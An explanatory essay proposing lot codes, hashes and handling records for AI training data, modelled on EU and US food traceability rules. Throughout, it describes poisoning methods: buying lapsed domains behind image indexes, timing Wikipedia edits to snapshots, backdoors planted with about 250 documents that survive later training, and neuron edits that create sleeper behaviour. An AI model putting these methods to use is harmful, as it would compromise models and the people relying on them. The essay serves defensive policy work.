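# Traceability and liability rules for contaminated AI training data

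## How training data reach a model, and how they become contaminated

Training data are the texts, images, recordings and worked examples from which an AI model learns. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, learns from hundreds of billions of words or more, and no single organisation writes or reads them all. Strangers publish web pages, volunteers edit encyclopedias, paid workers write sample answers, and a chain of intermediaries collects, filters and passes on the results. Harmful material that enters at any of these points can change how the model behaves. Traceability rules require the parties along the chain to keep records, so that someone who finds a fault can trace it to its origin and to everyone who received it. Liability rules determine who pays for the harm. Food law has long had both kinds of rules, but lawmakers have only begun to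 write them for training data.

### From a web page to a released model

Much of the text used to train language models comes from the public web, including articles, forum replies and code. Other data come from annotators, whom companies pay to label images, write answers or pick the better of two replies. Web authors usually publish through a host, a service that stores web content or datasets and lets others download them, such as Wikipedia, a code repository or a social network. In *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, Sheh and Geappen (2025) sort the parties in the supply chain by role and point out that authors and hosts may both be unaware that their material has become part of a dataset.

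The curator is the next party, a person or body that selects, cleans or labels data and assembles them into a dataset, for free or for sale. Some curators distribute a snapshot, which is a copy of the content at one point in time. Wikipedia does this for its own content, and Common Crawl does it for a large part of the web. Other curators publish only an index, a list of web addresses with a caption or label for each, and the user must fetch the content. The image dataset LAION-5B is an index of five billion addresses and captions, and the pictures themselves would fill several hundred terabytes. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) explain in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that storage costs, privacy and copyright all give curators reasons to publish an index. With an index, however, a curator may check one picture and a user may later receive another, because whoever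 owns the address can change what it shows.

Curators also build datasets out of other datasets. LAION-Aesthetics consists almost entirely of images from the larger LAION-2B-en. Most people download the content of an index with a free third-party program. One of these, img2dataset, accounted for about three quarters of the traffic that Carlini and colleagues recorded in the experiment described below. Whether anyone checks the files on arrival therefore depends largely on its settings, although its developers neither choose the data nor train a model.

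Data vendors sell finished collections to developers, the organisations that train models, or hire annotators to produce data to a developer's specifications. The developer prepares text for pretraining, the first stage of training, by filtering it, removing duplicates and mixing the sources in chosen proportions. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in this enormous collection. Further training, also called post-training or fine-tuning, uses far fewer examples to turn the model into an assistant. These examples are sample conversations, comparisons between answers and tasks with a checkable solution. The developer then sells access to the model or publishes its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

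Anyone who downloads published weights can train them further and release the result as a new model, but they receive the weights without the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on hidden faults in models, says this is normal for many organisations, which get a model from outside and can see little or nothing of what went into it.

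| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Author of a web page | The page; seldom who copies it | The page, at any time, even after a curator has listed it |
| Annotator | The instructions and the items to label | The labels and answers |
| Host | Uploads, edits and download requests; seldom the purpose of a download | What stays online, and when snapshots appear |
| Curator | The content on the day of collection | Which items go in and with what labels; for an index, nothing at the address itself |
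| Data vendor | Its own sources and workers | Selection, instructions to workers, quality checks |
| Developer | The data as delivered, and the model's behaviour in tests | Filters, mixture, training, release |
| Later developer | The weights and any documents that come with them | The further training only |

### Four kinds of contamination

Contamination means harmful material in training data, whether it was added deliberately or by accident. (Machine-learning papers often use the word instead for the leaking of test questions into training data.) Poisoning is deliberate contamination meant to change how a model trained on the data behaves. Much of the research on poisoning concerns backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase, and then does what the attacker wanted. Ordinary testing tends to miss backdoors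 because the testers do not know the trigger.

Training data can be contaminated by accident, with material that may have been harmless in its original context. Sheh and Geappen mention out-of-date textbooks and medical fiction in the data behind a tool that summarises conversations between doctors and patients. A model can also learn the wrong lesson from ordinary data. If every cow in the training pictures stands on grass, the model may learn to identify cows by the grass. Reese and colleagues call such faults "natural" trojans and found that an attacker can sometimes exploit them just like planted ones, which makes the distinction between a flawed model and a sabotaged one less clear.

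Illegal content is a separate case because the wrong is holding it or passing it on, whether or not it alters any model. The curator of LAION-5B withdrew the dataset in 2023 after researchers found links to suspected child sexual abuse images in it. Such cases are legally awkward when the dataset is an index of links, because its curator may never have stored the images that users downloaded by following them.

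Finally, a model can inherit a fault from another model. Developers often train on text that an older model wrote because it is cheap and plentiful, and they do so unknowingly when a curator collects AI-written articles from the web. Developers of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, record a capable "teacher" model at work and train a new model on the recordings. A web page that misleads the teacher can then contaminate the recordings even though nobody tampered with the dataset. A fault can also pass more directly, through the weights, when a developer starts from somebody else's contaminated model. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews experiments in which a planted behaviour outlasted later training on trustworthy data, so the fault may remain even if the developer uses only clean data.

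When someone first notices a bad behaviour, nobody may know which of these four cases applies. Duties to keep records and to investigate therefore have to cover all four, even if the penalties differ.

### How easily contamination enters, and how little is enough

Before 2023, most research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could alter the training data. Carlini and colleagues examined whether an outsider could do so in ten image datasets distributed as lists of web addresses. When a domain's owner stops paying for it, someone else can buy it and control what the old addresses show. In 2022 the team counted the images on lapsed domains that were for sale. A buyer with $1,000 could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. For $60 a year, a buyer could still have controlled at least 0.01% of each dataset, or about 40,000 of the 408 million images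 in LAION-400M. New datasets were vulnerable too. COYO-700M had taken nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release a buyer with $1,000 could already have controlled 0.1% of its images.

The team then bought six domains for each dataset, served no images from them, and logged the requests they received. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have tampered with. To test the effect of tampering, they trained an image model on their own machines with 1,000 images swapped, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The model misclassified the chosen image in 60% of attempts. Attempts to make a safety filter flag an innocent image as indecent succeeded more than 90% of the time. The team also searched two of the datasets for signs of a real attack and found none, although they did find a speculator whose domain returned advertisements.

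Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way, because the snapshots that developers use are taken on a public timetable. Volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but a bad edit that is live when its page is copied stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated from 18 months of editing history that well-timed edits could have reached 6.5% of the English articles in a snapshot. For the other language editions they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest figure was 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and they expect that bans and limits on rapid editing would keep a real attacker well below these numbers.

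Contamination can reach a developer in these scenarios even though every curator and every writer of download tools is honest. This is a problem for any rule that makes payment depend on finding a wrongdoer among them. For indexes, the remedy is simple in principle. The curator publishes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and the user discards any file that doesn't match. The maintainers of six datasets added hashes after the researchers' warning, but three datasets released after the paper first appeared had none. Two older collections of faces had carried hashes for years, but among the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. Strict checking also shrinks the dataset. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. Many of the other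 1.8 million had presumably only been resized or re-encoded.

Researchers used to express the amount of poisoned material needed to affect a model as a percentage of its training data. This implied that an attacker would need more poisoned documents for larger models, which train on more data. In October 2025 a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested that assumption in the largest pretraining experiments on poisoning up to then. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They trained each size on the amount of text then thought best for it, about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, and also tried half and double that amount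 for the two smaller sizes. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set to teach the model to produce gibberish when a trigger appeared, a crude behaviour that is easy to measure.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team measured success by the rise in perplexity, a score of how improbable a text looks, after the trigger. They counted a rise of 50 as a visible breakdown and recorded rises above 200. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

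The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where the team planted a backdoor that made an assistant comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. The assistant still behaved normally without the trigger. Fine-tuning data often come from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, though Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied the practicality of this route much less than that of poisoning the open web.

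Souly and colleagues cite a calculation that edits to the estimated 6.5% of Wikipedia's text would amount to about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset. That is more than a thousand times the share that was enough to poison the 13-billion-parameter model, so an attacker could succeed even if the Wikipedia estimate is far too high.

The experiments had limits that matter for policy. One backdoor only made the model produce gibberish on cue, which is a nuisance, and more complex behaviours may need more documents. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened a second backdoor, which made the model switch languages. Most importantly, the team did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the further training that every commercial assistant goes through. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested this a year later. The researchers followed the published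 recipe of an open model, OLMo 3, to build an agent that works through a computer's command line. They poisoned only the pretraining data and kept all three later stages of training clean, and the backdoors survived. A clean final stage therefore does not prove that a model is clean, and a rule that covered only the last dataset before release would miss this route.

The later stages are also vulnerable. In November 2026, Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) described in *Trained to betray* how poisoned post-training datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a partly or fully trained model) can lead a coding agent, which writes and runs software, to run an attacker's code on the machine where it works. A victim could suffer theft or damage within minutes, which makes compensation a more pressing question than it is when a poisoned model produces gibberish.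 Two days earlier, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) had reported that someone with access to a capable model could plant a hidden behaviour by editing fewer than ten of its neurons, the small computing units that make up a network. That attack needs no bad data, so provenance records, which show where data came from, who handled them and what was done to them, would not reveal it. The records therefore have to track the model's weights as well.

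### Whose job the developers think it is

Records and checks depend on people who see them as their job. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 practitioners in companies, universities and open-source projects on four continents about the harms their systems might cause. The participants readily acknowledged such harms but nearly always placed the responsibility for dealing with them elsewhere in the supply chain.

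A researcher near the top of the supply chain, who worked on general methods for improving models, compared himself to someone whose equipment makes pipe that a customer turns into gun barrels: "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun." An engineer in the middle assembled a translation demonstration from existing components. He did not take full responsibility for the framework he built on, and he expected the client who deployed the service to carry the final responsibility. Further down, a technical lead at a virtual-reality company with defence customers was glad that programme managers stood between him and the users, but uneasy that his product relied on a platform whose owner he did not trust. Widder and Nafus trace much of this to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts so that developers don't have to understand how each other's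 parts work. Modularity is good engineering, but it also gives everyone a respectable reason not to examine the parts other people built.

Two of the interviews directly concern data. A student building cancer-detection software did not know how the X-ray machine had produced his images, so he could not judge the limits of his dataset. The researchers believed better documentation would not have solved this, because he was not in a position to interpret it. Another engineer watched the videos that a client had supplied and described as "object tracking". She saw garment workers at their machines from six in the morning to nine at night and realised that the system would report their breaks. Her team let the project stall until the client left.

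The study covered only 27 people, 26 of them men and some recruited through personal contacts, so it cannot show how common these attitudes are. Its questions also concerned bias and misuse more than contaminated data. But later work describes the same gap. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) connects it to weak record-keeping, which makes the point of failure hard to find and lets each participant plausibly blame another. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that a supplier may withhold what it knows about a risk, probably for commercial reasons, or may not know that it created one. Some risks arise only when several suppliers' parts are combined in the finished system. A duty to disclose known risks would help only when a supplier knows about a risk and withholds that information.

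### What food has in common with data, and where it differs

Food regulators face much the same difficulty. A head of lettuce passes from grower to packer to processor to shop, and each handler sees only part of the journey. The hazard is usually hidden, because bacteria can be on a leaf without changing its look or taste. Processors also mix their supplies, so one bag of chopped salad can hold leaves from several farms, and a small contaminated delivery can end up in thousands of bags.

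Food law makes contamination traceable without requiring anyone to understand the whole supply chain. Each manufacturer records its suppliers and the batch numbers, or lot codes, of its ingredients. As Sheh and Geappen describe, when someone finds contamination, the manufacturer can alert the supplier, who can warn every other manufacturer that bought from the same batch, and products that contain none of it can stay on sale. This model is attractive for an industry whose engineers consider only their own module, because they would need to know little more than their immediate suppliers and customers.

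Rules borrowed from food might not work for data. Food is eaten once or spoils, whereas data can be copied without limit, and every copy has the same effect as the original. When a curator deletes a dataset, the copies that others have made remain, as do the smaller datasets that other curators have drawn from it.

Investigators cannot find a contaminated document by inspecting a trained model, because the model contains only weights, which all the training documents shaped together. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a model with a backdoor behaves normally under almost all conditions. Reese and colleagues found that statistical inspection of weights works much better on small models than on large ones. Working backwards from the model to the trigger did better in their programme's tests but takes a great deal of computing, and they judge the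 traditional methods infeasible for today's largest language models. Nobody yet knows how to remove a known backdoor completely. Microsoft reported in November 2026 that frontier AI agents can spot anomalous edits to a model's weights, but such edits are easier to detect than behaviour the model absorbed during ordinary training.

The remaining difference from food contamination is that an attacker may deliberately adapt to the checks, which bacteria cannot do. Some food suppliers have also done this. Before 2008, Chinese milk suppliers added melamine to watered-down milk because it raised the reading on the standard protein test. With data, however, adaptation is routinely expected. Carlini and colleagues warn that if curators replaced exact hashes with ones that tolerate small changes to a picture, an attacker could craft images to pass, and that delaying Wikipedia's snapshots would lead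 attackers to target articles and languages with fewer moderators. Souly and colleagues see an advantage for the defender in moving second. The attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents first, and the developer can later inspect the dataset and the finished model with whatever methods exist by then, provided that someone has kept the dataset.

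## What to record: lots, handling events and codes that stay with the data

Keeping an old dataset helps an investigator only if someone can tell where each part came from. Food law offers two designs for such records. The older one requires each firm to record its immediate suppliers and customers. The newer one, which so far covers only certain foods in the United States, also requires firms to assign a code to each batch and later handlers to record that code.

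### One step back, one step forward

Article 18 of the EU's general food law, Regulation 178/2002, requires every food business to be able to name its suppliers and the businesses that bought its products, but shops do not have to record their shoppers. In its guidance, the European Commission (2016) says firms should keep at least names and addresses, the products, the delivery dates and, where appropriate, the quantities. The Commission considers batch numbers helpful but not compulsory. The regulation does not expressly require a firm to link incoming goods to outgoing ones, or to record how it splits and combines batches. A miller could therefore comply by listing fifty farms and two hundred bakeries, without recording which farms' grain went to which bakeries.

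The US Congress chose much the same design in the Bioterrorism Act of 2002. Under its regulations, food firms must record their immediate sources, their immediate recipients and the transporters. They must produce these records within 24 hours if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reasonably believes that a food poses a serious health threat. Manufacturers, processors and packers must also record lot numbers if they exist. Distributors, warehouses and shops need not record lot numbers, and farms are exempt from all of these rules.

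The US health department's Office of Inspector General tested these records for its report *Traceability in the Food Supply Chain* (2009). Investigators bought 40 items from shops, ten kinds of product in each of four metropolitan areas, and asked the firms along the chain who had supplied them. They could trace only five items through every stage: three cartons of eggs, a container of yogurt and a bottle of water. The eggs had gone straight from a farm to a shop. For 31 items, they could identify only the firms that had probably handled them. For each of the other four, at least one firm gave no information about where the item might have come from.

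Of the 118 firms required to keep records, 70 broke the rule because they could not supply all the contact details, and a quarter of the managers who answered did not know about the requirement. But most of the firms that kept no lot numbers were not breaking the law. All 21 retailers interviewed and 30 of the 44 distributors and warehouses kept none, because nobody required them to. Of the 38 processors, packers and manufacturers that were required to keep lot numbers, only two failed to do so.

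Mixing caused much of the remaining trouble. Of the 37 facilities that bought directly from farms, 15 mixed the products of more than ten farms, and almost half of those mixed the products of 100 or more. For one bag of flour, the warehouse that had stored the wheat could not narrow the source further than all the farms that had delivered in the previous harvest season. The sample was small, and the investigators counted an item as traced only if ten or fewer farms had contributed to its lot, so flour and milk were unlikely to count. Flour is still the relevant case for anyone drafting rules on data, because web text, like flour and unlike a carton of eggs, combines material from many sources.

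*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes the same limit in AI supply chains, using the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a party cannot see along its chain. A firm generally knows whom it deals with, and perhaps whom those parties deal with, but often nothing further. One-step records fit within this horizon because each firm records only what it already knows. An investigator can trace data beyond any one firm's horizon by following the records from firm to firm, provided every firm answers and can match its purchases to its sales. If one firm does not, outside knowledge will rarely fill the gap, because researchers have documented few of the relationships between organisations in these chains (*Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, 2026).

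A developer can easily meet the backward half of the duty for data by recording where and when it downloaded a dataset. The forward half is harder because a host that offers free downloads doesn't know who is taking the files. It could require people to register, but that would end anonymous access to open data. The same problem has come up in European data protection law. Cobbe and colleagues cite a ruling that people have a right to know who received their personal data, but that a firm can instead give the categories of recipients if it doesn't know who they are. To keep downloads open, a drafter could require the recipient to keep the record and let the host publish warnings that name the affected files.

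### A code that follows the food

The FDA issued its Food Traceability Rule in 2022, after outbreaks in which nobody could narrow the source to particular suppliers. In 2006 American grocers pulled all spinach from their shelves, and in 2018 federal agencies advised people to avoid all romaine lettuce. Frank Yiannas, a former FDA deputy commissioner, recalls both outbreaks in the foreword to *Food Traceability* (2023), a primer from the Council for Agricultural Science and Technology (CAST).

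*Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods* (2022) applies to foods on a published list. It requires records at points in the supply chain called critical tracking events, which are harvesting, cooling before packing, initial packing, the first receipt on land of food from a fishing vessel, shipping, receiving and transformation. The record for each event must contain a set of specified information, called key data elements.

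For example, a tomato grower records the field, quantity and harvest date and passes these details to the packer. The packer assigns a traceability lot code and links it to the farm, the field and the packing date. A distributor that ships the tomatoes must pass on the code, a product description, the quantity, the date, the addresses of the sender and receiver, and the place where the packer assigned the code. The receiver keeps the same details. Businesses that only store or ship the tomatoes may not change the code. If a processor chops them for fresh salsa, it gives the salsa a new code and records which lots it used and how much of each.

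The code identifies a lot only within the records of the place that assigned it, so that place's name must stay with the code. With both, according to FDA's *Traceability Lot Code*, investigators who find a code in a shop can skip the distributors and go directly to the packer or processor. Firms must hand over their records within 24 hours of a request, or within another reasonable time that the FDA accepts. In an outbreak, all but the smaller firms must supply them as a sortable spreadsheet, so that an investigator can combine many firms' records without retyping them. The FDA offers a template with one sheet for each event and one column for each data element. Each firm must also explain in a written plan how it assigns codes.

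Congress has barred the FDA from enforcing the rule before July 2028, so nobody yet knows how well the full system works. The rule does not require lot codes for raw commodities that firms mix from separately managed farms before processing, except for most fresh fruit and vegetables. Some firms that handle the exempt commodities must keep one-step records instead. The exemption may be sensible for food, but a web crawl is also a mixture of raw material from unrelated sources, so a data rule with the same exemption could leave out most pretraining text.

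Another gap, according to Western Growers (2026), an association of fruit, nut and vegetable producers, is that the FDA's rule misses importers and brokers who never take physical possession of the food. In the EU, brokers have to keep records whether or not they handle the goods. The European approach suits data better, because the curator of an image index may distribute billions of web addresses without holding any of the images.

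### Breadth, depth and precision

No rule can require a record of everything. Economists at the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service (Golan et al., 2004) argue that complete traceability is impossible even for a packet of beef, because hundreds of inputs and processes go into it. They describe a tracing system by its breadth, depth and precision, and anyone drafting a rule has to decide on each.

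Breadth is the amount of information in the records. A coffee buyer might care about pesticides, wages, the decaffeination solvent or the size of the farm, and each interest would add to the records. Data rules attract similar additions because some people want to trace contamination, while others want to enforce copyright, protect privacy or improve annotators' pay. These may all be good reasons to keep records, but tracing contamination requires only the data's origin, the parties that handled the data, the changes made at each step and a way to identify the files later.

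Depth is how far back or forward the records reach. Records need to go back only to the processing plant to confirm that coffee is decaffeinated, but they must go back to the harvest to support a claim about harvesters' wages. For bacteria, Golan and colleagues suggest that a firm's records may need to reach only as far as the last "kill step", a process such as cooking that destroys the bacteria. The Food Traceability Rule follows this logic and largely exempts food that goes through a kill step.

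Training data have no known equivalent of a kill step, the stage in food processing, such as cooking, that destroys pathogens. Filters miss some contaminated data, and later training on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor. The records therefore have to reach back to the first fixed copy of the material and, if a model wrote some of the text, to that model.

Precision depends on the size of the unit the system tracks and the error rate it tolerates. A system that tracks whole grain silos cannot isolate one farm's wheat. For data, the unit could be an entire web crawl, everything collected from one website on one day, or a single document.

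Private firms choose very different levels of precision. Golan and colleagues regard this variety as efficient, since each firm invests until further detail costs more than it is worth. That argument is strongest where a firm bears the costs of its own failures. A food company with vague records has to recall more food, may damage its reputation, and may be unable to prove that the contamination happened in somebody else's plant. An AI developer that has never had to recall a model has less reason to pay for precision, even if its users would benefit.

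### What a lot of data is, and who gives it a code

*Defining the Collective Intelligence Supply Chain* (Barclay, Preece and Taylor, 2018) treats data as a raw material to be tracked and proposes a supply-chain model for data that crowds of online workers produce for AI systems. The Food Traceability Rule is a more detailed model, but its central terms need new definitions for data.

A data lot is a fixed version of a dataset or of part of one. If a curator corrects a dataset every week without changing its name, each week's version is a different lot, and a record that gives only the name does not show which one was used. The FDA lets each firm choose the size of its lots and notes that smaller lots may mean less food to recall. But Western Growers reports that companies' records do not match, because some define a lot by field and others by ranch, block or planting. For web data, one workable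 default would be to treat everything that one curator collected from one website in one crawl as a lot. A poisoned site would then affect one small lot, and data from unaffected sites would stay in use.

Whoever first puts the content in a fixed form should assign the code. For a Wikipedia snapshot this is the host, for a crawl the curator, and for made-to-order answers the company that employs the annotators. Web authors can't do it, because they often don't know that anyone is copying their pages. Similarly, under the food rule, a firm that receives food without a code from an exempt supplier, such as a very small farm, must assign one itself, unless the firm is a shop or restaurant. By the same reasoning, anyone who downloads the pictures listed in an index without hashes creates a new lot and should give it a code, since the pictures may have changed since they were indexed.

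The main advantage of a lot code in food is that it lets investigators skip the firms that only moved the goods. They can skip fewer parties in a data supply chain, because nearly every party changes what it receives. If each change produces a new lot with a new code, investigators have to look up the inputs at every party. The record linking inputs to outputs, which Article 18 leaves optional, is therefore the most important one.

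Documents in a mixed dataset remain separate, unlike milk from two farms in the same tank. Each document can therefore carry the code of its source lot in an extra field beside the text, however many times the data are filtered or mixed, while the dataset as a whole receives a new code at each step. An investigator who finds a harmful document could then read its origin directly from that field. The HHS inspector general recommended in 2009 that the FDA consider something similar for food, with each facility recording every farm and firm that had previously handled a product. However, anyone can delete a document's code or enter a false one.

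### What a hash shows

Hashes, the file fingerprints that some index curators already publish, help when lot codes are deleted or false. A hash is often only 32 bytes long, but if the hashing method is sound, nobody can in practice construct a different file with the same hash. The lot code records who handled the data, but the hash identifies the data themselves, so a curator who kept the hashes can still recognise every unaltered file if someone strips the codes from a dataset and republishes it under another name.

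A matching hash shows only that a copy is identical to the file someone hashed earlier, not that the file is true, harmless or written by its supposed author. If a curator collects a poisoned page and hashes it, later checks will pass even though the page is poisoned. A list of hashes also does not prove that a supplier listed all its files, or that a developer trained on the files listed. The date of the list needs separate evidence, such as a copy deposited with a third party at the time.

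A mismatch is just as easy to misread, because even a harmless change produces an unrelated hash. A web page changes when the site rotates an advertisement, updates a visitor count or corrects a comma. Resizing a picture also changes its hash, which presumably explains most of the mismatches in the 2018 image dataset. A rule that treated every mismatch as contamination would throw away mostly good data.

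The simplest remedy is to distribute the content itself, so that nobody has to fetch the live page again. Where storage or copyright prevents this, a curator of text can record a second hash that covers only the main text, without menus and advertisements, along with the version of the program that extracted it. An attacker can fool hashes that tolerate small changes to a picture, but these hashes still help find altered copies of a file already under suspicion.

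### Which steps make a new lot

The food rule counts mixing, repacking and relabelling as transformation, along with processing. For data, a workable test is whether a step changes which items are in the dataset, what the items contain, or how often each appears. Copying a dataset to another server or compressing its files does none of these, so the code stays the same. Compression does change the files' hashes, so the record must list the new hashes beside the old code.

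Filtering is a transformation even though it only removes data. If a filter discards nine tenths of a crawl but misses the poisoned pages, their share of the remaining data becomes ten times as large. Their number does not change, and Souly and colleagues found that a poisoning attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned documents. The record should name the filter's version and settings, so that someone who later discovers that it misses certain content can find every dataset that relied on it.

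Deduplication, the removal of repeated items, causes a problem that has no parallel in food. Suppose lots A and B contain the same article. The developer keeps the copy from A and deletes the one from B. Months later, investigators find that an attacker planted the article in B, and the curator of B withdraws that lot. The developer's records show that nothing in the finished dataset came from B, yet the article is still there under A's code. To prevent this, the record for each surviving item has to list every lot that held a copy.

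A record of mixing needs the amount taken from each lot, as in the salsa example, and the number of times each lot was repeated, because developers often train a model on their preferred sources several times. Synthetic rewriting, in which a model paraphrases documents or turns them into questions and answers, is the hardest case. No hash connects the new text to the old, and the model that did the rewriting may have introduced a fault. The record should therefore list that model's version as an ingredient, alongside the source documents. If the model has its own record of training lots, an investigator can trace the fault back through those too.

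The table below shows how the adapted events and data elements might look. The last row covers the model's weights, since someone can tamper with them without touching any data.

| Event | Nearest event in food | Who makes the record | Lot code | Main data elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Harvesting and initial packing | Curator, or host for a snapshot | New | Web addresses or other origin; dates; collecting program and version; hash of each item |
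| Annotation | Processing | Annotation company or curator | New | Input lot; version of the instructions; coded worker identities; dates |
| Release or delivery | Shipping | Supplier | Unchanged | Code and who assigned it; hash of the whole lot; date; recipient, if known |
| Download or receipt | Receiving | Recipient | Unchanged, or new if there is none | Immediate source; date; result of the hash check; missing files |
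| Filtering | Culling and trimming | Whoever runs the filter | New | Input lots; filter version and settings; number of items in and out; hashes of removed items |
| Deduplication | None | Whoever removes the copies | New | Input lots; matching method; for each item kept, every lot that held a copy |
| Mixing | Mixing | Curator or developer | New | Input lots; amount taken from each; repetitions |
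| Synthetic rewriting | Processing | Whoever runs the model | New | Source items; model and version; instructions given to it |
| Training or editing of weights | None | Developer | New code for the weights | Starting weights; data lots in order of use; edits; hash of each saved checkpoint |

The records also have to last longer than those for food. American firms keep food records for two years under the traceability rule. The European Commission suggests five years as a general guide, but only six months for highly perishable goods and, for products with a "best before" date, the shelf life plus six months. Data have no shelf life, so the equivalent would be to keep the record for as long as anyone offers the lot or a model trained on it, and for some years afterwards.

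### When nobody knows exactly which lot

Food distributors say that they can't always tell which lots they are shipping. The FDA described their difficulties in a May 2026 discussion paper that Congress had in effect ordered, *Identifying Additional Flexibilities for Satisfying the Food Traceability Rule’s Lot-Level Tracking Requirement*. Pallets often arrive with several lots on them, and lots mix further in the pick slots, where warehouse workers take cases to fill orders. Some distribution centres told the FDA that they would have to scan every case to record the correct lot codes.

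Some firms therefore want permission to record a "reasonable range", all the codes a shipment could plausibly contain. The FDA asked whether it could cap such a range at two or three codes. It also described a system of inferred codes, where software calculates the likely lots from arrival dates and picking order. A distributor might report ten boxes each of lots 5, 6 and 7 and add that lots 4 and 8 could be present. The paper left the decision open.

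At a public meeting in June 2026, supporters argued that estimated codes reflect how warehouses work and would cost much less. Opponents replied that such codes could widen recalls and delay investigations, and some would accept them only as a temporary measure (Wolff, Warf and Taggart, 2026, *FDA's Food Traceability Public Meeting*). Western Growers had already objected to other firms building probabilistic models on its members' careful records instead of investing in their own records.

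A range of possible lots does more harm the more times firms use one in succession. Suppose an investigator has one harmful document from a dataset that went through four mixing steps. If exact records link each step to a single earlier lot, the search ends at one source. If each step may list three possible lots instead, the investigator has three lots to check after tracing back one step, nine after two, 27 after three and 81 after four. Only one of these 81 lots supplied the document. The true count may be lower, because different branches can lead to the same lot, and a cap of two codes per step would limit it to 16.

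The FDA's proposal for ranges covers only distributors that ship to retailers, near the end of the chain, so the number of suspect lots would usually multiply only once. But a trade group for large manufacturers asked for the same freedom, according to the transcript of the FDA meeting *Challenges and Solutions in Lot Level Food Traceability* (2026). Its example was a pallet assembled at the end of a shift from five cases of one lot and 45 of another. If firms could use ranges at every stage, the number of suspect lots would multiply at every stage too. Data pipelines mix data repeatedly, so allowing ranges could make their records almost useless, even if it does little damage in a warehouse.

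The lot code can also be lost when a distributor opens a case and sends a shop a few packets, which the trade calls "eaches", because the code was on the case. The FDA understood that this affects only a small volume of food for any one customer. At the June meeting, a representative of convenience distributors said that between 60% and 90% of shipments to convenience stores contain eaches. Both can be true, since a shipment may contain only a few loose packets. The distributors want manufacturers to print the code on every packet.

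The same thing happens to data whenever someone publishes a few thousand examples from a large dataset as a new dataset, without the original's documentation. The distributors' solution is much cheaper for data than for food, because a program can automatically write a code identifying the source beside every document, and no worker has to scan anything. The case for allowing ranges is therefore weak for newly collected data, but it is stronger for datasets that curators assembled years ago without recording sources. A rule could allow inferred origins when this older material first enters the system, provided they are marked as inferred and the most likely is listed first. Every later step would then have to be exact, so that the uncertainty would not grow.

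### Cost and trade secrets

Precise food tracing is expensive because it often requires keeping lots physically separate. A grain elevator mixes deliveries to produce grain of even quality, and *Food Traceability*, an article in the trade magazine *Prepared Foods*, warns that strict segregation by farm would prevent this. A manufacturer with 45 cases of one lot and five of another would need two pallets to keep them apart, which would take up more room in warehouses and trucks.

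A developer can mix data as thoroughly as it likes without losing the codes. Storing them costs little. A 32-byte hash for each of the five billion pictures in LAION-5B would take up 160 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of the several hundred terabytes the pictures occupy. For web pages with a few kilobytes of text each, the share is around 1%. The larger expense is the engineering work of rewriting software that now discards everything except the text, and of keeping old versions of datasets so that investigators can examine them when a code turns up. There are no good public estimates of that expense, and cost figures for food traceability are of little help. At the June meeting, a software seller cited the US agriculture department in putting the yearly cost to a small family farm at about $4,700, and offered his own product for under $500.

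Trade secrecy may provoke more resistance than cost. Developers regard their data sources and mixing proportions as valuable secrets, and a detailed record would also help copyright owners who want to sue. The food rule's protection for suppliers' names would transfer easily to data. Instead of telling customers where a code was assigned, a firm may give them a web address that only government officials can open, as long as the FDA has access without charge or delay. A data vendor could likewise deliver lots with codes that only an authorised investigator could trace to the source. The buyer could still act on a recall notice, because the notice needs to list only the codes.

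Hashes need similar care, because if a developer published the hash of every document, anyone could hash a public web page and check whether it was on the list. The developer can avoid this with a hash tree, a long-established technique. It combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single number represents the whole dataset. The developer publishes that number and keeps the rest private. Later, it can prove to an investigator that a particular document was in the dataset without showing any of the others. Even with a billion documents, the proof requires revealing only about 30 intermediate hashes. The developer also can't alter the dataset unnoticed, because the published number would no longer match.

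Some of this secrecy has a safety reason. Carlini and colleagues could identify which lapsed domains to buy because the indexes were public. A public register of every website behind a commercial model would help attackers in the same way, so full records should go to investigators rather than the public. Some curators will keep publishing their sources anyway, because outside researchers can then find faults that would otherwise be missed.

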